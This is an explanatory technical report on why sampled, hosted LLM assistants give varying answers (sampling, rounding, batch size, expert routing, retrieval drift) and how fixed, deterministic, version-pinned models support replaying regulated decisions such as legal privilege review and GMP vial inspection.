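# Deterministic, Version-Pinned Models and Sampled LLM Assistants in Regulated Decisions

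## Repeatable decisions, fixed models and sampled assistants

A decision is repeatable if an organisation can run it again from the same inputs and get the same result. This matters in regulated work such as lending, medicine manufacturing and litigation, because an auditor, an appeals body or a court may ask much later how a decision was made. Many such decisions now involve machine-learning software, some of which is far more repeatable than the rest. A small model with frozen parameters, running on the organisation's own computers, will usually return the same answer to the same input. An assistant built on a large language model (LLM), a system trained to predict text, usually picks its words partly at random. It also usually runs on a vendor's servers, and the vendor may have retired the model by the time anyone asks about the decision.

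Legal privilege review shows the difference clearly. In US litigation, each side must hand over relevant documents but may withhold confidential communications between client and attorney made to obtain legal advice. Courts check these elements one at a time. Sidley's *Generative AI and Privilege* describes *United States v. Heppner* (2026), in which a New York federal court refused to protect strategy papers that an executive had produced with an AI tool, partly because the exchanges with the tool were not confidential and were not with an attorney.

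Suppose that in May 2025 a reviewer at a law firm opens an email from a client's purchasing manager to the client's in-house lawyer, with an outside consultant copied. The manager asks whether a discount clause is all right to send, then spends three paragraphs on delivery dates. With help from software, the reviewer marks the email as privileged, and the firm withholds it. In November 2026, the opposing side challenges the decision and wants to see the software reach it again. Rerunning the software from recorded inputs is called a replay. The firm's procedure would also have come under scrutiny if it had instead handed over a privileged email by mistake. The Sedona Conference, which publishes guidance on litigation practice, advises parties to follow reasonable procedures to avoid producing privileged material by accident.

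### Inside a small classifier

If the software is a small classifier, text goes in and a score comes out. The program splits the email into tokens, the units of text that a model works with (whole words here, often fragments of words in language models). It turns the tokens and the address lines into numbers $x_i$, for instance 1 if a lawyer is among the recipients and 0 if not. It multiplies each number by a weight $w_i$, a parameter whose value comes from training, adds the products to a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

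$$z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In an example with invented weights, the constant is −2.0, a lawyer among the recipients adds 1.9, a phrase asking for advice adds 0.8, and an outside party copied on the email subtracts 0.4. An email with all three features has a total of 0.3, which gives a score of 0.57. If the firm has set the threshold at 0.50, the program labels the email privileged.

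Running a trained model on a new input is called inference, and in this example it involves no chance. A firm that has kept the weights, the threshold, the text-splitting program and the email will get 0.57 again in November 2026. The threshold matters as much as the weights, because raising it to 0.60 would reverse the decision without changing the model. Larger classifiers use many layers of sums instead of one, which makes the score harder to explain but doesn't change the procedure.

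### Inside a copilot

A copilot is a general assistant, built on an LLM and usually hosted by a vendor, that generates free text for a professional to use. A reviewer might ask it, "Is this email privileged, and why?" Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, first adds instructions to the prompt and looks for related content in the user's files, emails and chats, according to Microsoft. It then sends the enlarged prompt to an LLM and runs the reply through further lookups and safety and compliance checks. Microsoft says its consumer assistant also uses a system message, which is a standing set of instructions that the user does not write and that guides the system's behaviour.

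The typed question is therefore only part of the input, so repeating it word for word may not produce the same prompt. Microsoft limits the search to material that the signed-in user may open, so the same question from a colleague with narrower permissions can produce a different prompt. The mailbox has also changed by November 2026. The model may have changed too. In early 2026 Microsoft named models from both OpenAI and Anthropic among those behind the product, matched to the needs of each feature.

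Next comes the text itself, which the LLM generates one token at a time. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a raw score $z_i$, and a formula converts the raw scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Sampling means choosing the next token at random according to these probabilities. The temperature, $T$, controls how random the choice is. Suppose the reply so far is "The email is" and only two continuations matter, "privileged" at 60% and "not" at 40% when $T$ is 1. Two separate runs will choose different continuations 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become about 69% and 31%, and the runs still differ 43% of the time. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, and in theory every run gives the same result. In practice, tiny rounding differences on a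 vendor's servers can still change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable.

The example is deliberately a close call. If the model put 99.9% on "privileged", two runs at a temperature of 1 would disagree only once in about 500 pairs. Random variation is concentrated in the borderline cases, which an opponent also has most reason to challenge. Each random choice also affects the words that follow, because the model chooses each token based on the text so far. A run that has drawn "not" will tend to continue with reasons why the email is not privileged. Models that write out their reasoning first make many random choices before the verdict, and the runs can diverge at any of them.

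Law firms also use generative tools built specifically for privilege review. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) is a lawyer's account of using one, Relativity's aiR for Privilege, on roughly 500,000 documents in an antitrust case. For each document, the tool returned a prediction, a category and a written rationale, with a "borderline" category for unclear documents. Beforehand, an attorney spent nearly two weeks sorting the people and firms in the documents by whether their presence confers privilege, breaks it or has no effect. The prediction for the purchasing manager's email could depend on how that list classed the consultant, so a replay needs the list as it stood in May 2025. The author put the saving at about 75% of the estimated cost of having contract attorneys read everything, but still found substantial human checking necessary. The figure comes from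 one case, relies on an estimate, and compares the tool with human review rather than a small classifier.

### Static, deterministic, version-pinned

People often call a model "fixed" without saying which of three properties they mean. A static (or frozen) model's parameters do not change once it is in use. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. A version-pinned system uses one identified set of weights, software and settings, which changes only by a recorded decision. *Annex 22*, a 2025 draft rule on AI in medicine manufacturing from PIC/S, an international association of inspectorates, lists static parameters and deterministic output as separate requirements. This separation makes sense because many systems have one property but lack another.

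| System | Static | Deterministic | Version-pinned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier archived with its software and threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classifier that the vendor replaces each quarter under the same product name | Yes, until replaced | Yes, until replaced | No |
| Classifier that learns from every correction | No | Only between corrections | No |
| Language model on the firm's own server, software locked, temperature 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes |
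| Hosted language model under a dated name | Yes | Not as a rule | Weights only |
| Hosted language model under a name the vendor can redirect | Only until redirected | No | No |

The two hosted rows depend on the difference between a snapshot and an alias. A snapshot is a particular model version, often with a date in its name. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a new version. OpenAI's *Changelog* has examples of both. The alias `gpt-5.6` leads to `gpt-5.6-sol`, while `chat-latest` follows whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI moved `chat-latest` to newer versions in June and August 2026 and announced both moves. A silent update is a change to a hosted system that its users do not hear about before it takes effect.

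According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias and `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot, although the names look alike, because the company changed its naming scheme between the two. Anthropic does not alter a snapshot's weights, but it says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change, and that these changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI likewise sped up two of its models by about 40% in February 2026 and reported the weights unchanged. A snapshot name therefore fixes the weights but not all of the surrounding software, so it receives only partial credit in the table.

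Snapshots also expire. If the reviewer in May 2025 had used `o4-mini-2025-04-16`, an OpenAI snapshot then only a few weeks old, the challenge in November 2026 would have come after the model's shutdown date, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives as 23 October 2026. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns call for less, and it may in some cases sell dedicated capacity after a shutdown. A firm that reads the notice can rerun decisions already in dispute before the shutdown, but not decisions that are disputed only later.

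### Two kinds of small model

"Small model" can mean a compact classifier, like the one that scored the email at 0.57, or a small language model, which generates text like a copilot but has at most about 10 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes, which fits on one server-grade graphics card. Microsoft says small language models can generate, summarise, translate and classify text, but are less broadly capable than large ones.

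A compact classifier and a small language model can both be static and version-pinned, because a firm can keep the model file and lock the software around it. They differ in determinism because the classifier has no sampling step, while the language model samples unless someone sets it to greedy decoding. The language model may also give an answer such as "probably privileged, though the consultant complicates matters", which a person or another program must then turn into a decision. An engineer can avoid both problems by using the language model as a classifier, comparing the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" as its next token with a threshold instead of having it generate text.

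It also stops giving reasons. Arnold & Porter raise the same trade-off for the classifiers some vendors build for privilege review, which give no rationale for each document, and suggest that some cases don't need one. The writer made little use of the rationales and found the categories much more helpful. A classifier can also supply categories if its builders train it on them.

### Four meanings of "reproducible"

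Measurement science distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. NIST's *TN 1297* (1994), a guide from the US standards institute, defines repeatability as the closeness of agreement between successive measurements of the same quantity under the same conditions. These conditions include the same procedure, observer, instrument and location, and a short interval between measurements. Reproducibility is the closeness of agreement under changed conditions, and a valid claim of reproducibility must specify what changed. By these definitions, a replay after eighteen months tests reproducibility even if the firm, model and email are the same, because the interval is no longer short.

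Computing uses the words differently. *Artifact Review and Badging*, published by ACM, the main professional society for computing, defines repeatability as researchers being able to reliably rerun their own computation. Reproducibility requires an independent group working with the original materials. The firm's own replay would count as repeatability, and the opposing expert's as reproducibility. ACM swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replication" in 2020, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology*. A contract or court order that asks only for a "reproducible" system can therefore mean several things, four of which matter for decisions like the one about the email.

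The strictest standard requires identical bits, so every digit of the score or every character of the reply must match. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) treats this as a reasonable expectation for most computations, but accepts that parallel processors can produce slightly different numbers that are equally credible. It also notes that rerunning faulty code gives the same faulty result. If the classifier wrongly learned from its training data to treat any email copied to a lawyer as privileged, an exact rerun will repeat that mistake.

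A looser requirement is that repeated runs reach the same decision, even if their outputs differ. The email is still classified as privileged if its score is 0.5743 instead of 0.5744, or if the assistant words its reply differently but reaches the same verdict. The relevant measure is the flip rate, the share of cases whose final decision differs between two runs.

Someone may instead require only that the error rate stay the same, which is measured over many cases and doesn't determine the decision on any single email. Suppose a system misjudges 500 of 10,000 emails, or 5%, on every run. If it misjudges the same 500 each time, no decision flips. If two runs misjudge entirely different emails, 1,000 decisions differ between them, a flip rate of 10%, although the error rate is still 5%. Validation means measuring that error rate on representative cases, before and during use. A practitioner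 panel described in *Defensible by Design*, from EDRM, an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence, considered it high-risk to let AI make the primary privilege determination, and wanted validation, statistical sampling and human oversight wherever a firm does so.

"Reproducible" can also mean that a complete record exists of what happened, whether or not it can be repeated. The National Academies recommend keeping the input data, intermediate results and outputs for nondeterministic steps that cannot be reproduced even in principle. For the copilot in May 2025, that would mean keeping the typed question, the added instructions, the retrieved emails, the model's name and settings, the full reply and the reviewer's final decision. Microsoft stores each exchange in the user's chat history, but the user can delete it, so a firm that expects its decisions to be challenged needs its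 own retention rule.

### Three positions

People who accept all of these distinctions still disagree about which systems to allow. Some would allow only static, deterministic, version-pinned models for any decision that someone may later have to defend, even if these are less accurate or have a narrower range. Others would keep the abilities of large models but remove the randomness and pin the surrounding software, so that a replay returns the same output. A third group would validate systems whose outputs vary between runs, relying on a measured error rate, a complete record and human review.

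## Why identical requests can give different answers

If the law firm asks a copilot the same question about the purchasing manager's email twice in one minute, using the same snapshot, the two replies may differ. Vendors deliberately introduce some of this variation by having the model choose words at random. The rest comes from rounding errors that change from run to run and from inputs the reviewer never sees.

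### Sampling

The formula that turns a model's raw scores, $z_i$, into probabilities at a temperature $T$ becomes simpler when there are only two candidate tokens:

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)/T}}$$

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Reproducibility* that this is the same curve that converted the small classifier's total into a score between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the two raw scores matters. Suppose "privileged" scores 12.4 and "not" scores 12.0. At a temperature of 1, the gap of 0.4 gives the probabilities from the earlier example, 60% and 40%, and two runs disagree 48% of the time. At 0.2, the gap counts five times as much, the probabilities become 88% and 12%, and two runs disagree about 21% of the time. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and uses greedy decoding.

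According to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a paper on how language models capture causal structure, vendors sample because text is more varied and closer to human language when the model does not always choose the most probable token. On a machine it controls, a firm can repeat the random draws by reusing the seed, the starting number from which a program generates them. The seed fixes only the draws, and rounding can still change the probabilities. For example, a draw of 0.5995 selects "privileged" if that word has a probability of 60.0%, but selects "not" if rounding lowers the probability to 59.9%.

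Some vendors no longer let users set the temperature to zero, the obvious remedy for varying answers. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, any non-default temperature returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5. Its *Release notes* (2026) warn that the setting can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. Other services accept the setting and ignore it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment in which language models sat a graduate economics exam, set the temperature to zero on every call. OpenAI's reasoning models reject that setting when called directly, but when the calls were sent through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many vendors, they returned no error and the setting had no effect. A firm that logs the temperature it requested may therefore record "temperature 0" for a model that ran at a different setting.

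### Rounding and near-ties

Computers store most fractions in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent. When a program adds a very large number to a very small one, the small one can disappear. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), give an extreme example:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

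The order of addition changes the answer, and a language model adds up thousands of products for each number it computes.

The effect grows as the number format becomes less precise. Many language models run in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format that keeps 7 binary digits after the leading one. FP16, also a 16-bit format, keeps 10, and the 32-bit FP32 keeps 23. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025, previously titled *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*) gives an example that adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two orders. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives a sum that rounds back to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 then rounds to 1.0 again. In FP32 the two orders give the same result.

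BF16 steps widen as numbers grow. Between 8 and 16 they are 0.0625 wide, so raw scores of 12.01 for "privileged" and 12.00 for "not" both become 12.00. The answer stays the same if the software breaks the tie by a fixed rule, such as taking whichever token comes first in the vocabulary. But if a different order of addition raises one score to the next step, 12.0625, that token wins. FP16 has steps of 0.0078 in this range and would keep the original scores distinct.

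Yuan and colleagues show a near-tie like this in two runs of one model on the same question. At the point where the answers split, the model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first run. In the second, "have" received 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose a different word.

Fu and colleagues measured how much such probabilities vary. They ran the same prompts 50 times, alongside a changing mix of other prompts, on four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and four types of AI chip. The probability barely changed for about 90% of the candidate tokens, and it changed by 5% or more for only about 1%. Most of the variation was in tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. The raw scores varied about equally across the whole range, but the curve that converts them into probabilities is nearly flat at both ends, so changes in the scores have little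 effect on probabilities near 0 or 1.

Four models from one family, ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, all showed fluctuations of similar size. A small language model is therefore no steadier than a larger one when both are equally confident in the next token. Its answers vary less only if it is confident more often or writes shorter answers.

A near-tie between tokens is more likely to occur in a longer answer, and a single changed token alters the input to every later step. Setting the temperature to zero still helps a great deal. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, explains that this setting confines variation to the few items where two options are almost equally likely, whereas sampling can change an answer wherever the model is not certain.

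### Server load and batch size

Because of rounding, two runs can differ if the program adds numbers in a different order, but this doesn't explain why the order would change when the model, software and chip stay the same. The usual explanation was parallel processing. Language models mostly run on GPUs, graphics processors that carry out thousands of small jobs at once. If each job added its result to a shared total as soon as it finished, the order of addition would depend on the order in which the jobs finished.

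Yuan and colleagues give this explanation in their background section, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes and rejects it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had also believed it, but found the rebuttal convincing. Thinking Machines Lab objects that a language model generating text almost never adds numbers in this way. Software libraries have moved to methods with a fixed order of addition, because these are almost as fast. Thinking Machines Lab also suggests multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times as a test. The results are identical to the last bit, although the GPU uses floating point and many parallel threads.

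The post attributes the differences to batch size instead. A server groups waiting requests into a batch and processes them together. When the batch is large, each GPU core has enough work to compute whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the program splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial totals. This groups the same numbers differently, which changes the rounding. The same question can therefore get slightly different scores at 3 a.m. than at 10 a.m., when thirty other customers are using the server.

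Batch size affects the model's matrix multiplication, normalisation (which rescales numbers between layers) and attention (which relates each token to the earlier ones). In attention, how the additions are grouped can also depend on whether the server processes a long prompt in one piece or several, and on how much of the prompt it has already processed and stored.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large model from Alibaba whose weights are public. The model generated 1,000 tokens each time and produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

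The researchers then replaced the relevant routines with batch-invariant ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size but run more slowly. All 1,000 texts were identical. This is strong evidence for the diagnosis, because variation caused by thread timing would have remained. But the test covered only one prompt and one model, and it measured differences in wording rather than in decisions. For example, both versions of the birthplace are correct, because Queens is part of New York City.

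In *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), LMSYS, the group behind the server program SGLang, also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of variation. Its work builds on the Thinking Machines post, so this is not an independent finding. Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *GYROval* (2026), warns that even at temperature zero "results will not be fully deterministic".

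Thread timing does affect the output of some other operations. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a comparison of AI chips, reports that one image-processing operation gave three different outputs in 10,000 identical runs on AMD hardware but was deterministic on Nvidia hardware.

The diagnosis means that a hosted model's reply depends partly on the other requests in its batch, which nobody at the law firm can record. The server as a whole is deterministic, since the same requests in the same batches would produce the same replies, but the reviewer sends only one of those requests. An exact replay in November 2026 would need to recreate the batches that the vendor's server formed in May 2025.

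A firm also cannot lower the risk by asking for a particular batch size. Two studies found opposite patterns, but they measured different things. Fu and colleagues repeated runs on one GPU while changing the other requests in the batch, and found that probabilities fluctuated more in larger batches. Yuan and colleagues compared runs across different numbers of GPUs and found more variation with smaller batches.

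### Number formats and hardware

A vendor may also run the same model on different kinds of hardware. Yuan and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero. They used twelve configurations, which varied the type of Nvidia GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). In BF16, accuracy varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The table gives its results on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

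| Number format | Standard deviation of accuracy across configurations | Standard deviation of answer length |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 percentage points | about 9,190 tokens |
| FP16 | 5.74 percentage points | about 5,990 tokens |
| FP32 | 0 | 0 |

Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is a little under three problems. On the larger MATH500 test, the same model's accuracy in BF16 varied by only 1.04 points. The text of the answers varied far more, as over 90% of the BF16 answers diverged somewhere between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write out long reasoning, had a standard deviation of 1.71 points on AIME'24 in BF16. A copilot that reasons at length before judging an email is therefore more exposed to this variation than one that answers immediately.

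The number format a model runs in can change its answers even when everything else stays the same. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 and FP16 runs of six models, of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, on the same GPU. Between 49% and 100% of the answers differed, depending on the model and the test. Repeated runs within one format were identical, so a firm that tests its system only by rerunning it on the same server would not notice the problem. The differences would appear when an auditor loaded the same weights on a machine with a different default format.

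Du and colleagues traced the changes to near-ties between the scores of the top two tokens. In one set of 100 mathematics problems, 59 answers from the small model TinyLlama diverged, and in 30 of these the top two tokens had exactly equal scores in BF16 at the point of divergence. Rounding errors built up through the model's layers in every answer, including those that did not change. Whether these errors changed an answer depended on the gap between the top two scores. In 24 of the 59 pairs, the two answers differed in length, by up to 236 tokens.

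Digits were eight times as common among the changed tokens as their overall frequency would predict, which matters for any decision that depends on an amount or a date. Many of the changes did not affect the final answer, since 58% of TinyLlama's final answers agreed although only 41% of its texts did. But accuracy can stay stable even when individual decisions change. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 19 of 100 answers switched between right and wrong while the total score moved by one point.

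### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models, including the Qwen model in the Feynman test, use a design called mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, the experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to the few experts that score highest for it. When two experts' scores are nearly tied, rounding can also change which one the router chooses. The token then passes through different parameters, which can change the result much more than the rounding error itself.

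Engineers who train mixture-of-experts models regularly see identical inputs produce different outputs because they often use one program to generate text and another to update the weights. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains that the two programs can send the same token to different experts even when the parameters and input are identical, which widens the difference between their outputs. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) identifies these routing mismatches as the main source of instability in reinforcement learning for these models.

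Zhu (2026), in *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, isolated the step in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash adds together the outputs of the six experts that process each token. Six outputs can be added in 720 orders, and Zhu tried all of them at a single layer, keeping everything else fixed. For one Chinese prompt, which began with a friend phoning yesterday, many of the orders were numerically equivalent, leaving 360 distinct cases. The model continued the story with layoffs in 202 of these cases, hiring in 113, and something else in 45.

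The example shows only that such a change is possible. Zhu used a coarser way of adding than the software's normal one, and when the arithmetic matched the normal method, the text stayed the same in all 192 trials. The experiment also doesn't measure how often real servers change the order of addition. Rounding is essential to the effect. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic, and Verifiable Distributed Inference* (2026) reports that a model running entirely on whole numbers, which add up the same in any order, chose the same experts on every type of machine tested.

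In some model designs, other requests can affect the result even without rounding. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) describes an image model in which each expert can process only a set number of tokens per batch. When too many tokens are assigned to one expert, the model leaves the excess unprocessed. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) describes another design, in which the experts select tokens from a group and some tokens get no expert. In both designs, the rest of the batch can affect whether a token is fully processed. A firm can't assume that its hosted language model works this way, but it can ask the vendor.

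### Retrieved documents, tools and hidden text

If the material that a copilot adds to the typed question changes, even perfectly deterministic arithmetic will not bring back the old reply.

Copilots often find relevant documents by converting each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looking for the embeddings closest to the question's. Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025) tested whether such searches return the same results each time in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*. With fixed random seeds and an unchanged collection, five runs of each set-up returned the same documents in the same order, on ordinary processors, on GPUs and across four linked computers. This held even for approximate search methods, which many engineers suspect of being random.

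Adding documents had a much larger effect. Adding about 1,980 documents to a collection of about 7,920 pushed out an average of 20% of the original top 50 results across 100 queries, and over a third for some queries. The results that remained kept their relative order. Changing the embedding model had an even larger effect. Any two of the three models tested had only 43% to 54% of their results in common.

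The tests used public web passages rather than a company mailbox, but the same thing can happen to the purchasing manager's email. By November 2026, eighteen months of new correspondence may have displaced the message that explained the outside consultant's role, and the copilot would then judge the email without it. The firm can avoid this by saving the retrieved text, because a list of file names would not be enough if someone later edited or deleted the files.

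Results from web searches and other tools are harder to repeat because the firm doesn't control the source. A page can change, and the search service can rank it differently. The firm's own administrators can also change the results. According to Anthropic's release notes, its managed agents (programs that carry out tasks with tools on Anthropic's servers) began to follow each organisation's list of permitted and blocked websites in October 2026. If an administrator blocks a legal database in June, a search that used it in May will return different results, even with the same question and model.

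The hidden instructions that come with a request can vary too. Many include the current date, and a question such as "Has the deadline for this claim passed?" should get a different answer a year later. Users can also save standing instructions and forget about them. A reviewer who once told the assistant to "be cautious about waiving privilege" might get different verdicts from a colleague who did not. Since October 2026, organisations on Anthropic's enterprise plan have been able to retrieve their members' saved instructions through a compliance interface, and can therefore keep them with the record of a decision.

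Occasionally a different model answers. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 has safety filters for cybersecurity, and customers can choose to have refused requests sent automatically to another model, such as Claude Opus 4.8. A privilege question would rarely trigger the filter, but an email about a data breach might. The log should therefore record which model replied as well as which one the firm requested.

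### Which of these affect a small classifier

A compact classifier has no sampling step and writes no text, so it avoids the largest sources of variation. Its output still depends on its inputs and on floating-point arithmetic. A small language model on the firm's own server falls between the classifier and the hosted copilot in how much its answers can vary.

| Source of variation | Compact classifier | Small language model on the firm's server |
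|---|---|---|
| Sampling | No | Yes, unless set to greedy decoding |
| Batch size | Only if it varies, and only for scores very close to the threshold | Yes, if it varies |
| Hardware and number format | Yes, for scores very close to the threshold | Yes |
| One token changing the rest | No | Yes, unless the answer is a single token |
| Expert routing | Not in ordinary designs | Only in mixture-of-experts models |
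| Retrieved documents and tools | Only if it looks up some of its inputs | Only if the firm connects them |
| Dates and hidden instructions | Only if the date is an input | Yes, but the firm writes them |

Inputs that depend on a lookup deserve the most attention. The example classifier checks the recipients against a list of lawyers. If the in-house lawyer has left the company and someone has removed their name from the list, the total falls by 1.9 and the score drops from 0.57 to 0.17. The model has not changed, but the email is no longer marked as privileged.

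Hardware usually causes much smaller differences. According to *The Integer Alibi* (2026), Schlögl and colleagues showed that the instructions a processor uses, or the algorithm a GPU uses, can change a network's output across machines and sometimes on a single one. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) describes another of their experiments, in which one copy of a program ran ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on 75 computers with processors of the same general type. The exact outputs fell into as many as 26 groups. The team also constructed images that received different labels on different processors. An opponent could in principle do the same with a document, but ordinary inputs rarely fall so close to a boundary between labels.

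*Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) gives one example of how rarely the label changes. The study collected 25,820 recordings, each altered in a way that had changed a small speech classifier's answer. A second run on a GPU reproduced every classification, while a run on an ordinary processor changed 26 of them, or 0.1%. All 100 unaltered recordings kept their labels on both. The median difference in score was about 0.0000014. The rate of label changes for everyday inputs is probably lower, because the altered recordings had already changed the classifier's answer once.

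A difference of that size could not change the result for the email, which scored 0.57 against a threshold of 0.50, but it could for a document that scored 0.5000001. The firm can list in advance every document that scores within, say, a thousandth of the threshold and send those to a person for review.

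## The case for allowing only fixed, deterministic models

One way to avoid most of this variation is to keep copilots out of contestable decisions and allow only fixed, deterministic models. The clearest official statement of this approach is the July 2025 draft of Annex 22 from PIC/S and the EU. The draft would add a chapter on AI to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP), which govern how companies make medicines.

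The draft is not yet binding. The consultation closed on 7 October 2025. The EU had not adopted a final text by August 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a vendor's guide. The European Medicines Agency is reassessing the exclusion of generative AI from the PIC/S draft.

### What the draft would allow

The restrictions apply to critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. An example would be a camera system that inspects filled vials and rejects cracked ones. The model in such a system would have to be static, so it could not keep learning from new vials during production, and it would have to give identical outputs for identical inputs.

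The draft contrasts deterministic output with "probabilistic output", meaning output that might change when the same input is run again. A classifier may still report a 97% probability that a vial is cracked, provided it reports 97% for that image every time.

The draft then excludes generative AI and LLMs from critical applications and presents this as a consequence of the two conditions. However, an LLM can apparently meet both. In the Thinking Machines experiment, an LLM with frozen weights repeated its text exactly once the routines were batch-invariant. The draft would still exclude that model because it is an LLM. "Identical outputs" is also ambiguous, because rounding can change a small classifier's score slightly from one processor to another without changing its label. A manufacturer could avoid that problem by always using the same type of machine.

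Companies could still use LLMs for work that has no direct effect on patients, products or data. Qualified staff would be responsible for making sure each output is suitable for its purpose.

### Provisions that assume a fixed model

Much of the rest of the draft would be hard to apply to a system that varies or that a vendor can alter. Under its rules on change control, a manufacturer must document any change to the model, the surrounding system or the production process, and decide whether to test the model again. Changes to the objects the model examines, such as a new shape of vial, count too. The manufacturer must fully justify any decision not to retest. It cannot follow these rules if the vendor updates the model without telling it.

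Configuration control means keeping the model exactly as it was when tested and detecting any unauthorised change. A manufacturer that holds the model file can compute its checksum, a short code that will almost certainly change if any part of the file does, and compare it each morning with the original file's checksum. A customer of a hosted model cannot run this check because it does not have the file.

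The draft also calls for feature attribution, a record of which features of the input contributed to each result during testing. Reviewers look at these features before they approve the test. They might find, for instance, that the model has been rejecting vials because of a reflection from the inspection lamp. One of the methods that PIC/S suggests is SHAP, which divides a model's output among its inputs. For a classifier that adds up weighted features, and if the features are independent of one another, the contribution of feature $i$ to the total is

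$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the feature's average value in a comparison set. In the privilege example, a lawyer among the recipients has a weight of 1.9. If half of the comparison emails have such a recipient, this feature contributes 1.9 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.95, to the purchasing manager's email.

LIME, another suggested method, alters the input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. If the output also changes by chance, some of what LIME fits is noise. LIME usually picks its alterations at random, so its explanations of even a deterministic model can differ slightly between runs unless an engineer fixes the seed.

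Finally, the system should log a confidence score for each test prediction where applicable, and the model should have a threshold that keeps it from deciding unsuitable cases. When the score is very low, PIC/S wants manufacturers to consider having the model return "undecided". If the score varied between runs, the same vial could be "rejected" on one run and "undecided" on the next. When a copilot writes "I am 90% sure", it generates that figure the same way it generates the rest of its text. A manufacturer could steady the scores and attributions by averaging many runs, but it would have to do this for every vial.

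### A test describes one version

Suppose the vial classifier misjudges 20 of 1,000 test vials. Its measured error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%. That result still applies as long as the manufacturer keeps the same model and next year's vials resemble the test vials. If the vendor replaces the model, the result applies only to a system the factory no longer uses.

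This is a strong argument for version pinning but a weaker one for determinism. Engineers can also use the same 1,000 vials to estimate the average error rate of a frozen model that samples its answers. Determinism helps more when they investigate individual failures. They can run the model again on the 20 misjudged vials, see the same mistakes and look for a common cause. A sampled model would judge some of the 20 correctly the second time and misjudge some vials it had judged correctly before.

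Determinism also removes an opportunity to cheat, because repeating a test on the same data gives the same result. If a sampled model has an even chance of passing its acceptance test on each run, a manufacturer that runs the test four times has a 94% chance of at least one pass. PIC/S wants companies to record how many times they have used each set of test data, which would expose the extra runs.

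### Replaying a decision

By replaying a decision, a reviewer can confirm the old answer and also find out what it depended on. When the law firm reruns its classifier on the purchasing manager's email and gets 0.57 again, the opposing expert can ask how small changes to the email would have affected the score. Removing the outside consultant raises it to 0.67, while removing the phrase asking for advice lowers it to 0.38, below the threshold of 0.50. The expert now knows that the decision depended on that phrase and can argue about whether the manager was really asking for legal advice.

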